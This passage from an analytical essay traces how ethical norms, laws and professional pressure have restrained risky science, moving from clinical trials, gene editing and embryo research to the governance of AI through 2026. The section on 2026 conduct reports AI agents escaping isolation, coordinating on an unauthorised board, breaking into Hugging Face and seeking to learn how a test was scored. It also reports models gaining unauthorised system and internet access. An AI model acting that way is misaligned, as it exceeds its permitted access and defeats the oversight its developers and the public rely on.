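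Compliance was still patchy a decade later. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that reached their main results between 2014 and 2017, and found that researchers had registered 64 per cent of them before starting them. Editors have to turn down interesting papers to enforce the rule, and evidently some do not.

### A law with no fines

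Congress went further in 2007 and required sponsors of certain trials to post results on the same registry within a year of completion. The detailed regulations took another ten years. From January 2018 a sponsor that missed the deadline risked a fine of more than $10,000 a day.

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre used the regulations' criteria to identify which of the registry's 316,342 trials the law covered, then excluded those that were not yet due or had permission to delay. Of the remaining 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9 per cent) had reported results on time, and 63.8 per cent had reported at all. Sponsors had broken the law on the 2,487 trials not reported on time. They estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, and found no record that it had collected any.

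Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4 per cent reported on time. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and similar sponsors, and about twelve times as high for the quarter of sponsors with the most trials as for the quarter with the fewest.

The 73 per cent jump and the 40.9 per cent come from rules that required different things, so comparing them doesn't show that editors have more influence than Congress. Registering a trial takes little work and happens at the start, when the researcher still hopes to publish. Posting full results takes much more work and happens when the money has often run out and the paper has already appeared or never will. The 1997 law is a fairer comparison because it required much the same act as the editors' rule, on the same website, and the editors clearly did better.

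DeVito and colleagues think that only routine fines will improve reporting. The FDA has preferred reminders, and in March 2026 it sent them to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It said that 29.6 per cent of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no reported results (FDA, 2026), a little better than the 36 per cent of 2019 if the two counts are comparable. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency had refused a petition asking it to impose penalties. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, counted 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021.

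The FDA's commissioner blamed companies for hiding bad results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who advise such companies, blamed missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over whose job it was. The audit partly supports both explanations. Experienced sponsors did far better, which suggests that much of the failure is disorganisation. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, which is consistent with deliberate hiding. Fines would probably reduce both problems, since a disorganised sponsor could hire someone to meet the deadline rather than pay $10,000 a day for missing it.

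### Martin Cline

In July 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two young women with beta thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, by putting new genes into their bone marrow cells. His university's review committee had considered the plan for more than a year and rejected it that month because it wanted more animal studies first. Cline treated one patient in Jerusalem and the other in Naples. He used spliced DNA without telling the Israeli hospital, which had approved something else. The treatment appears to have neither helped nor harmed the women.

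After the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story that October, Cline's colleagues condemned him, and he resigned as head of his division but kept his professorship. The serious penalty came from NIH, which had funded much of his research. It withdrew some of his grants and, for three years, gave a report of his conduct to anyone reviewing a new application from him. Treating the patients abroad did not protect him, because the conditions on American grants applied to the grant holder wherever he worked.

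Nobody is known to have repeated Cline's offence in the United States during the next ten years, and the first approved treatment took place in September 1990, after long public review. His punishment probably helped, because anyone able to attempt gene therapy in the 1980s depended on the same agency. Researchers were also easier to deter because the available methods hardly worked, which gave them a good scientific reason to wait.

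Researchers who would never have treated a patient without approval did not have the same fear of breaking a lesser rule, which required them to report serious adverse events promptly. Nobody had lost a grant for late reporting. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in an approved gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, whose researchers had not properly told regulators about earlier side effects. NIH then asked other laboratories using similar viruses to check their records. They disclosed 691 serious adverse events, of which they had reported only 39 promptly.

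### He Jiankui

He Jiankui knew the ethical guidance on embryo editing well and thought he was following it. The week news of the edited twins broke in November 2018, *The CRISPR Journal* published five ethical principles for such work by He and his colleagues, which it later retracted. He had edited the embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, which their father had. But doctors can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing the sperm, so the experiment failed the American academies' condition that there be no reasonable alternative.

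Several American scientists had known something about his plans. Some tried to talk him out of it, but none raised a public alarm. The guidance listed what scientists should not do but did not provide anyone to report violations to.

When He Jiankui described his editing of human embryos at the Hong Kong summit, the organisers called it irresponsible but could do no more. His university in Shenzhen dismissed him in January 2019, after provincial investigators found that he had used a forged ethics approval. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. By then a third edited child had been born.

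Disgrace alone did not deter everyone. In June 2019, after He Jiankui had lost his job but before his trial, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov told *Nature* that he planned to implant edited embryos too. In October, Russia's health ministry said this would be premature, and Rebrikov did not go ahead. By the end of 2025, nobody other than He had announced the birth of a gene-edited baby, which suggests that the combination of prison, regulators and poor safety data has deterred others so far.

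It is a weak test of the punishment, though, because few people have the skills, the embryos and a willing clinic. Prison in China also does little to deter investors in countries with looser laws, and the companies formed in 2025 to edit embryos have treated He Jiankui's case mainly as a lesson in how not to proceed. He left prison in 2022 and returned to gene-editing research.

### The 14-day rule

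In 1979 an American government advisory board suggested that researchers should not grow human embryos beyond 14 days, five years before Mary Warnock's committee proposed the same limit in Britain. For decades scientists everywhere appeared to obey, but embryos in a dish died after about a week, or nine days at most. Perfect compliance as late as 2010 therefore did not show that scientists were willing to follow the rule.

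The real test of the 14-day limit began in 2016, when teams led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz in Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou in New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. Both stopped because of the limit. In Britain, growing an embryo past it is a crime that carries up to ten years in prison, and the fertility regulator licenses each research project. Brivanlou was bound only by professional guidelines, with no federal law against going further, so over this short period the voluntary rule and the criminal one produced the same conduct.

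They diverged in 2021, when the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its ban on growing human embryos past 14 days. The society set no new limit, but recommended case-by-case review and asked national academies and funders to discuss the question with the public. It argued on scientific grounds that researchers have almost no tissue to study from the second to fourth weeks, when the embryo lays down its basic body plan and many pregnancies fail.

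Critics replied that the public had accepted embryo research partly because it came with a fixed limit, and that scientists were removing the limit just as they became able to exceed it. This complaint seems fair about the timing but less fair about the substance, because the 14-day limit was always a compromise and the Warnock committee knew it had to choose some number. The society's members also wanted to do the research themselves, and no outside body had to agree to the change.

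Changing the limit takes longer where it is in statute. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended 28 days in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator backed the same limit in 2024. The argument for 28 days is that doctors can sometimes obtain tissue from later stages after an abortion, so researchers need embryos in a dish mainly between day 14 and day 28.

Researchers can now grow structures that resemble embryos from stem cells. In 2023 an Israeli team led by Jacob Hanna described one that looked much like a 14-day embryo, made without sperm, egg or womb. Most embryo laws don't clearly cover these models, so researchers may not need to wait for new laws. British scientists and ethicists wrote a voluntary code for the models in 2024, which has no single time limit. In 2025 the International Society for Stem Cell Research banned transferring them to a womb or growing them to the point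 where they could survive. No laboratory can yet grow them that far, so that part of the ban restricts scientists about as little as the 14-day rule did in 1990.

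## Observation of AI since 2020: the encyclical, open letters and professional rules

Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, and the companies that build the most capable ones don't depend on public grants or scientific journals, so churches and scientists who want limits have mostly had to persuade those companies. It is too early for studies like those of papal visits and trial registries, so the evidence consists of speeches, company documents, polls and news reports. These can show who asked for what and what happened next, but rarely why it happened.

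### The Rome Call

On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation minister. The signatories accepted six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023. Cisco and the Archbishop of Canterbury followed in 2024, as did leaders of several Asian religions at a ceremony in Hiroshima. Nobody audits the signatories or penalizes them for breaking the principles.

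Signing the Rome Call required little change from Microsoft, which had published six principles two years earlier that were nearly the same. Facial recognition is a better test of the Call's influence, because the Call named it as a technology that needed regulation. In June 2020, less than four months after signing, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress had passed a law governing it. But Amazon, which had not signed, suspended police use of its own system the same week. All three companies were responding to the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

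In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note comparing artificial and human intelligence. *Antiqua et Nova* argues that AI imitates some products of intelligence without understanding them, and that the people who build and use it remain responsible for what it does. The note is mainly for parents, teachers and clergy, so it contains no commitments for companies to sign.

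### What Leo XIV asked for

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and released it ten days later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes his warning that AI tends to "amplify the power of those who already possess" wealth, expertise and data. He asked developers to put the common good before profit. He wanted "adequate regulatory tools" from lawmakers, according to Flores (2026) in *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*. He also wanted decisions about life, liberty and the use of force to stay under human control. He wrote that people have a responsibility to guide, change and sometimes reject AI's applications, which could encourage a worker who refuses a task.

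In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) explained why he had written that AI must be "disarmed". He meant freeing it from ways of thinking that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death, and he compared this with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament. He said he had chosen a strong word to attract attention. The word did attract attention, but a chief executive can agree that AI should be disarmed without giving anything up. In contrast, the American bishops took a position in 1983 on who could fire which weapons first, so the Reagan administration fought them over the wording.

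He was more specific on 30 October, when he spoke to AI researchers at the Vatican. Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that the Pontifical Academy for Life held the meeting jointly with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He opposed giving AI systems legal personhood, because anyone they harmed would face "a faceless entity" instead of a responsible human being. He also said a reliable system was worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one that nobody could adequately predict or control.

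His last point, which he called perhaps the most urgent, was that people already know many of the right principles but lack institutions to apply them, with shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for harm. The Vatican's own record supports this, since the Rome Call consists of principles with no institution to enforce them.

### Endorsements and official texts

Politicians who disagree on most issues praised the encyclical. The National Catholic Reporter lists the American vice president, JD Vance, and Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, who read two paragraphs of it aloud at a press conference. Bill Gates wrote in August that it "lays a strong foundation for the work that needs to be done". Among the critics, the investor Peter Thiel said the pope was acting as a "Chinese communist agent" in calling for regulation.

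Praise for the principle often came with no change of policy. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, agreed that AI must serve human dignity, then warned that governments would use any sweeping power over AI to censor and spy on citizens. Camara (2026) reported in *EU Says Pope Leo's AI Vision Mirrors Europe's Own Rules* that officials in Brussels said the pope's values were already in European law. At the time, the European Parliament was moving to ease parts of the AI Act, the main European law on AI.

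The clearest official use of the encyclical is a set of letters from Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose district covers part of Silicon Valley. After co-leading a delegation to meet the pope, he wrote to the heads of Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Khanna (2026) asked Meta to say by 1 September which of its policies fitted the principles of dignity and equality, how these affected its decisions on products and employment, and whether it agreed with the pope. A company could answer all three questions without changing anything, and one congressman in the minority party could not compel a reply.

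Catholic organisations are trying to turn the encyclical into law. The Jesuit Conference, which represents the order in the United States and Canada, sent Congress policy suggestions on inequality, defence, children and workers' rights, and planned to follow up with meetings, according to America, a Jesuit magazine. In August Leo told Catholic legislators that AI needed independent oversight so that "no single ideology or interest" would decide its values, the National Catholic Reporter reported. Flores quotes Catholic policy experts who say the encyclical is entering discussions of child safety and labour law in Congress and the states, though they have an interest in thinking so. Elham Tabassi, who directs the AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, expected the encyclical to influence conversations but not to drive legislation.

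Some supporters already credit the encyclical with more influence. *Pope Leo XIV's New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent*, in the admirer's newsletter Letters from Leo, points out that within days of the release Vance quoted the encyclical to Air Force cadets and Trump signed an order on AI that he had previously shelved. The order must have existed before the encyclical, and the newsletter's case that the pope influenced it rests mainly on timing.

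A case from North Carolina shows how easily the encyclical can be credited with something it did not cause. *The Pope's AI Warning Could Help Workers Seek Religious Exemptions* (Gil, 2026) suggests that employees may cite Leo when they ask not to use AI at work. Erin Maus, a software engineer, won such an exemption from her employer, a large technology and entertainment company, but she is a Unitarian Universalist and got it before the encyclical came out. A Catholic who made the same request could now show a manager a papal text, as a Catholic miner could after 1891. That may become one of the encyclical's more practical uses.

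### Approval of the pope and views about AI

Leo was popular before he released the encyclical. In the summer of 2025 Gallup found that 57 per cent of Americans viewed him favourably and 11 per cent unfavourably, the best result of any public figure on its list. Praise for the encyclical may therefore reflect what people already thought of its author. After *Laudato Si'*, Francis gained credibility on the climate, but concern about the climate barely changed.

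Americans had also become more concerned about AI before Leo spoke. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about it rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, then stayed at about half until 2025. Most of the increase followed the release of ChatGPT, when Francis was still pope. In October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

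A poll taken five months after the encyclical can't show whether it changed anyone's mind, and the summer's security incidents came in between. A panel survey begun before May 2026 would be better evidence. If Leo did affect opinion, the earlier studies suggest looking for the effect among weekly churchgoers.

### Companies that consulted religious leaders

At the launch of the encyclical, Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under commercial, geopolitical and personal pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He therefore wanted outside critics, "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend" (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). He asked the Church to work on three problems: sharing AI's gains with poor countries, imagining how people could flourish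 alongside it, and discerning what AI models are.

The invitation was risky for the Vatican because a company that shares a platform with the pope gains respectability whether or not it changes. The Inquirer also thought the dramatic launch overshadowed the document in some ways. But Olah had said publicly that companies like his can't be trusted to resist their incentives, and critics can quote that back at Anthropic.

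The two sides did not agree on the nature of AI. Olah said his team had found internal states in its models that functionally resemble joy, fear and grief, and that he did not know what this meant. Leo had written in the encyclical that AI systems do not live through experiences or know joy and pain, and in October he repeated that machines are tools, not persons.

Anthropic had been talking to religious thinkers for months by then. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with clergy, philosophers and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Greg Cootsona, a participant who runs a group called AI and Faith, recalled in Scientific American that Anthropic's staff had said, "These questions have become too big for us." Religious leaders also commented on the constitution for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which sets out how the model should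 behave and is used in training it. This could be a new form of rule drafting, since one sentence in the constitution can affect millions of conversations. But the constitution does not attribute its passages, so outsiders can't tell what the clergy changed.

Anthropic and OpenAI also attended the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable with religious groups in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reports that campaigners for AI regulation were sceptical. Their doubts seem reasonable, because a company that organises or funds a consultation usually chooses what it covers. Asking a rabbi how a chatbot should discuss grief, for example, commits the company to much less than asking whether it should release its next model.

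### Four statements by scientists

Researchers have relied on public statements as much as popes have. Between 2023 and 2025 they organised four major ones: a letter asking for a pause, a one-sentence warning about extinction, a call for international "red lines", and a demand to prohibit superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work.

| Statement | Signatories | Demand | Result by early December 2026 |
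|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No leading company paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | International summits, but no binding limit |
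| Red lines call, September 2025 | More than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, and over 70 organisations | A governments' agreement on forbidden uses and behaviour by the end of 2026 | No agreement |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | More than 100,000 people, from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon | Prohibit development until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | No prohibition |

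The heads of the leading companies signed only the extinction statement, which required nothing of them. Musk was setting up his own AI company, xAI, the month he signed the pause letter.

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The extinction statement probably gave the summit a sense of urgency and made an unusual subject easier for ministers to discuss. It is often given credit for the summit itself, but the British government had already announced £100 million for a task force on advanced AI that April, and the prime minister had met the heads of the same three companies six days before they signed.

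The signatories of the red lines call set a verifiable deadline, which governments are about to miss. On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to pursue a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026).

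### Experts who wrote rules

Scientists had more influence when governments asked them for advice or to draft a text. At Bletchley, governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 contributors and an advisory panel from 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, and a second followed in February 2026. The report summarises evidence on what AI can do and how it might cause harm, and by design it recommends no policies. Thirteen days after the first edition, at a summit in Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a general declaration on AI. Haas's theory predicts that uncertain governments will turn to a united group of experts, but the report records that its writers disagreed about how likely the worst outcomes were.

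Bengio also helped to lead the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code promise to assess severe risks, allow outside evaluation and report serious incidents, and in return they get a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The EU would have produced a code without Bengio because its own law required one, but he and the other chairs had a large part in deciding what it contained.

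California followed a similar course. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on frontier AI and sought advice from a group of academics led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two colleagues. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The senator who had sponsored the vetoed bill rewrote its successor along those lines, and Newsom signed it that September. Because each step is dated and documented, this is the best-traced case of experts shaping a formal rule on frontier AI. The new law was weaker than the vetoed bill, and the experts succeeded partly because their advice suited a governor who did not want to drive companies away.

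### Conferences and licensed professions

AI conferences have tried to act as gatekeepers. In 2020, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference first required statements on social consequences. Its organisers sent a small number of technically strong papers to ethics reviewers and rejected four. The following year they replaced the separate statement with a checklist. These measures may have made academics more careful, but frontier companies now keep many of their most important methods secret and don't need a conference to accept their work.

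The ACM, a computing society, can't stop anyone from writing software, and its code of ethics made no measurable difference to programmers' choices in an experiment. Licensed professions have more control, though only over how their own members use AI. In 2024 the American Bar Association told lawyers that they must understand the AI tools they use and check the results. Courts had already begun to fine lawyers who submitted invented cases, which gave the advice some force. Medical journal editors decided in 2023 that an AI system can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work, but neither this rule nor the bar's affects what an AI company may build.

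### Pressure from staff

AI companies depend on a few thousand people with rare skills, who could in principle halt risky work together, as the biologists did in 1974. Google employees showed how this might work in 2018, when about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

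The most successful threat of withdrawal was over who should run a company, not over safety limits. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff were able to reverse a decision by the company's own overseers, and they did so in support of management.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to let staff raise safety concerns anonymously and without retaliation. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which is close to what the employees requested. They deserve only part of the credit, because the academics advising Governor Newsom had also recommended whistleblower protection.

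Staff tried again in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to keep the same limits, and Catholic theologians filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the court case that followed. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. After criticism from staff and the public, it added clearer wording about surveillance.

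### What changed company conduct in 2026

The largest changes followed security failures. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

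OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training (Axios, August 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says that the company now trains these models without a live internet connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

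OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). A later version came out in November.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, November 2026). Two months earlier, chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). When Berg and his colleagues agreed to postpone experiments in 1974, nobody sued them on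 behalf of customers.

Even a security agency had to ask the companies to stop rather than order them to. In early December the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on breaking encryption, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (December 2026). The companies had told the government about the weaknesses they had found before announcing them. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods, but they did not announce a pause.

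### Did earlier moral argument prepare these responses?

OpenAI would probably have made both of its 2026 pauses even if nobody had ever written an open letter. Its models had attacked another company and run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, which any business would want to stop. Each pause came within weeks of a specific failure, whereas the 2023 pause letter and the encyclical led to no pause.

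Outsiders had more influence on the form of the response. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was ready to investigate in August because its researchers had been building that expertise since 2022. In 2023 they also proposed that companies state in advance which abilities would make them stop and add safeguards, and Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted versions of the idea that year. OpenAI's new rules require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. Nuclear and oil companies have long written these, and researchers, some of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent two years adapting them to AI. This looks like the work of a small expert community of the kind Haas described, which built organisations, drafted rules and had a method ready when a company needed one. But METR could investigate only with OpenAI's permission.

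The churches' influence on these events is harder to trace. Leo had insisted on human control and independent oversight, and he published the encyclical two months before the break-in, so it could have had some influence. But many other people had insisted on the same things for years, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than the unusual phrase "frugal comfort" in the Harvester judgment. Leo's approval still matters to campaigners. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership", according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who heard the October speech, endorsed all five of its points in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). Both had been warning about AI long before Leo became pope, and Tegmark's institute had co-hosted the meeting.

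Warnings may matter more in court. California has to persuade a judge that the attack was foreseeable, and a decade of published warnings that capable agents might escape their tests should make that easier. An open letter that changed nothing when it appeared could then help establish a company's liability years later, though the court has not yet ruled.

OpenAI's leaders have also begun to use language similar to that of the superintelligence statement. On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). The 2025 signatories had wanted a prohibition that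 would stay in place until scientists and the public decided to lift it, whereas this proposal would let companies set the limits among themselves, using a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

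## How far the conditions behind past successes hold for frontier AI

Proposals for governing AI often draw on how an older technology was governed. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, was a precedent for regulating AI. The letter that year asking for a six-month pause recalled the biologists' pause of 1974. Such comparisons assume that a particular condition made the earlier limit work and that AI meets it. They are misleading if something else caused the success, or if AI differs in a more important way.

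### What earlier comparisons found

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The same differences recur across those works: AI is software, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, outsiders find it hard to monitor, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, provides warnings from plans that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan failed, for instance, but governments did discuss putting atomic energy under international control.

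Her method favours that conclusion. She excluded works that debated the analogy without examining a nuclear case and works that made no recommendations for AI, so few works by people who think the comparison useless would have qualified. A comparison can also provide useful warnings without being a good basis for prediction. Predicting whether scientists could restrain AI as they helped to restrain missile defence requires taking the differences seriously, and nuclear history is only one case to predict from.

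Some of the differences between nuclear technology and AI are smaller than they look. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, say that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, whereas one AI system could help design both a medicine and a poison. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, answers that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line lay. Governments had to negotiate the line, and they adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

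In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four conditions: whether each was risky, had military as well as civilian uses, was hard for newcomers to develop, and involved physical things that a government could control. Nuclear technology met all four. Encryption was risky and had military uses, but anyone with the knowledge could write the software. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, then largely abandoned the restrictions in the late 1990s. Determined users had obtained it anyway, and the weakened versions that companies made for export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023.

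Vermeer concludes that the right governance model depends on what kind of AI emerges. Frontier AI seems to fit two of his cases at different stages. Training a model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which a government can track much as it tracks uranium. Once somebody releases or steals the finished model, it is as easy to copy as encryption software. So a body that wants a lasting limit has to act before release.

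Vermeer's account of genetic engineering is too generous. He classes the technology as having no military use, despite the secret Soviet weapons programme, and he relies on an essay by Paul Berg for the claim that everyone observed the 1974 pause.

*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, examines three technologies that people held back despite large potential gains: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially. The group concludes that social norms can slow a technology, especially when enforceable rules back them, and that scientists have most influence early on. A single journal editor can also undo a norm. After one broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

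The group has doubts about its own examples because much of the benefit would have gone to the public rather than to any company, so it is unclear how tempted anyone was. AI companies, by contrast, can charge for what they make, and thousands of people have already built careers on AI.

### Gatekeeping

Unlike the biologists, frontier companies don't need public grants, but they do need chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train advanced models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those. A government that controlled this supply could make safety checks a condition of buying. So far Washington has restricted exports mainly to slow China, and Klyman and Piliero say that Nvidia has repeatedly found ways around the rules. Churches and academies don't control the chip supply, so they could at most help write the conditions.

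Insurers help decide who can run a nuclear plant, because the law typically makes operators responsible for accidents and requires them to carry insurance. An insurer that could face a huge claim would want to inspect the plant before covering it. In late 2025, however, several American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, which would remove their reason to inspect.

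Large buyers can press AI developers to tighten or loosen their limits. The Pentagon used its contracts to press Anthropic to loosen its limits. Churches are buyers too. American bishops already decide which procedures Catholic hospitals may offer, so they could also refuse software that broke their rules. That would probably change medical products more than the underlying models.

The polygraph, or lie detector, shows the risk of restricting only some uses of a technology. American courts mostly refused polygraph evidence from the 1920s on, with scientists' support. But employers outside the federal government were giving job applicants more than a million tests a year, according to a 1983 government estimate cited in Issues in Science and Technology.

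### Withdrawal

Scarce AI staff could refuse risky work together, as the biologists did in 1974, but they can also put pressure on companies through their choice of employer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this account, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't require anyone to resign.

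The influence AI companies' staff have through refusing work may not last. By June 2026 AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. People still decide which models to train, so staff who refused together could cause delay. But if a company needs fewer willing people, it can more easily proceed despite refusals, much as Missouri needed only one anaesthesiologist for its executions.

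A pause can also alarm rivals. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to stop colleagues from publishing on nuclear fission, and some journals did hold papers back. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Igor Kurchatov in Leningrad noticed that fewer papers were appearing, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act. Frontier AI companies are already secretive, so a competitor can't easily tell whether a quiet laboratory has stopped its work or is continuing without publishing.

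Vermeer thought in 2024 that a moratorium on AI would probably fail while people disagreed about the risks, but that a frightening incident might change this. Events over the next two years fit his view fairly well. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) dismisses the pause proposed in 2023, arguing that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, though he still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

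### Rule drafting

Experts have most influence when lawmakers need technical detail that their own staff can't supply, and AI law needs a great deal of it. The EU's AI Act states many requirements in general terms. Its annexes list the uses that count as high-risk, and the European Commission can amend some of those lists without a new act. Much of the remaining detail comes from a joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, and a company that follows the finished standards is presumed to comply. National standards bodies send the committee's members, who are mostly unpaid for this work, so companies that can spare staff for years of meetings have an advantage. Scientists can also influence enforcement through a panel of independent experts, which can formally alert the EU's AI Office to a dangerous model.

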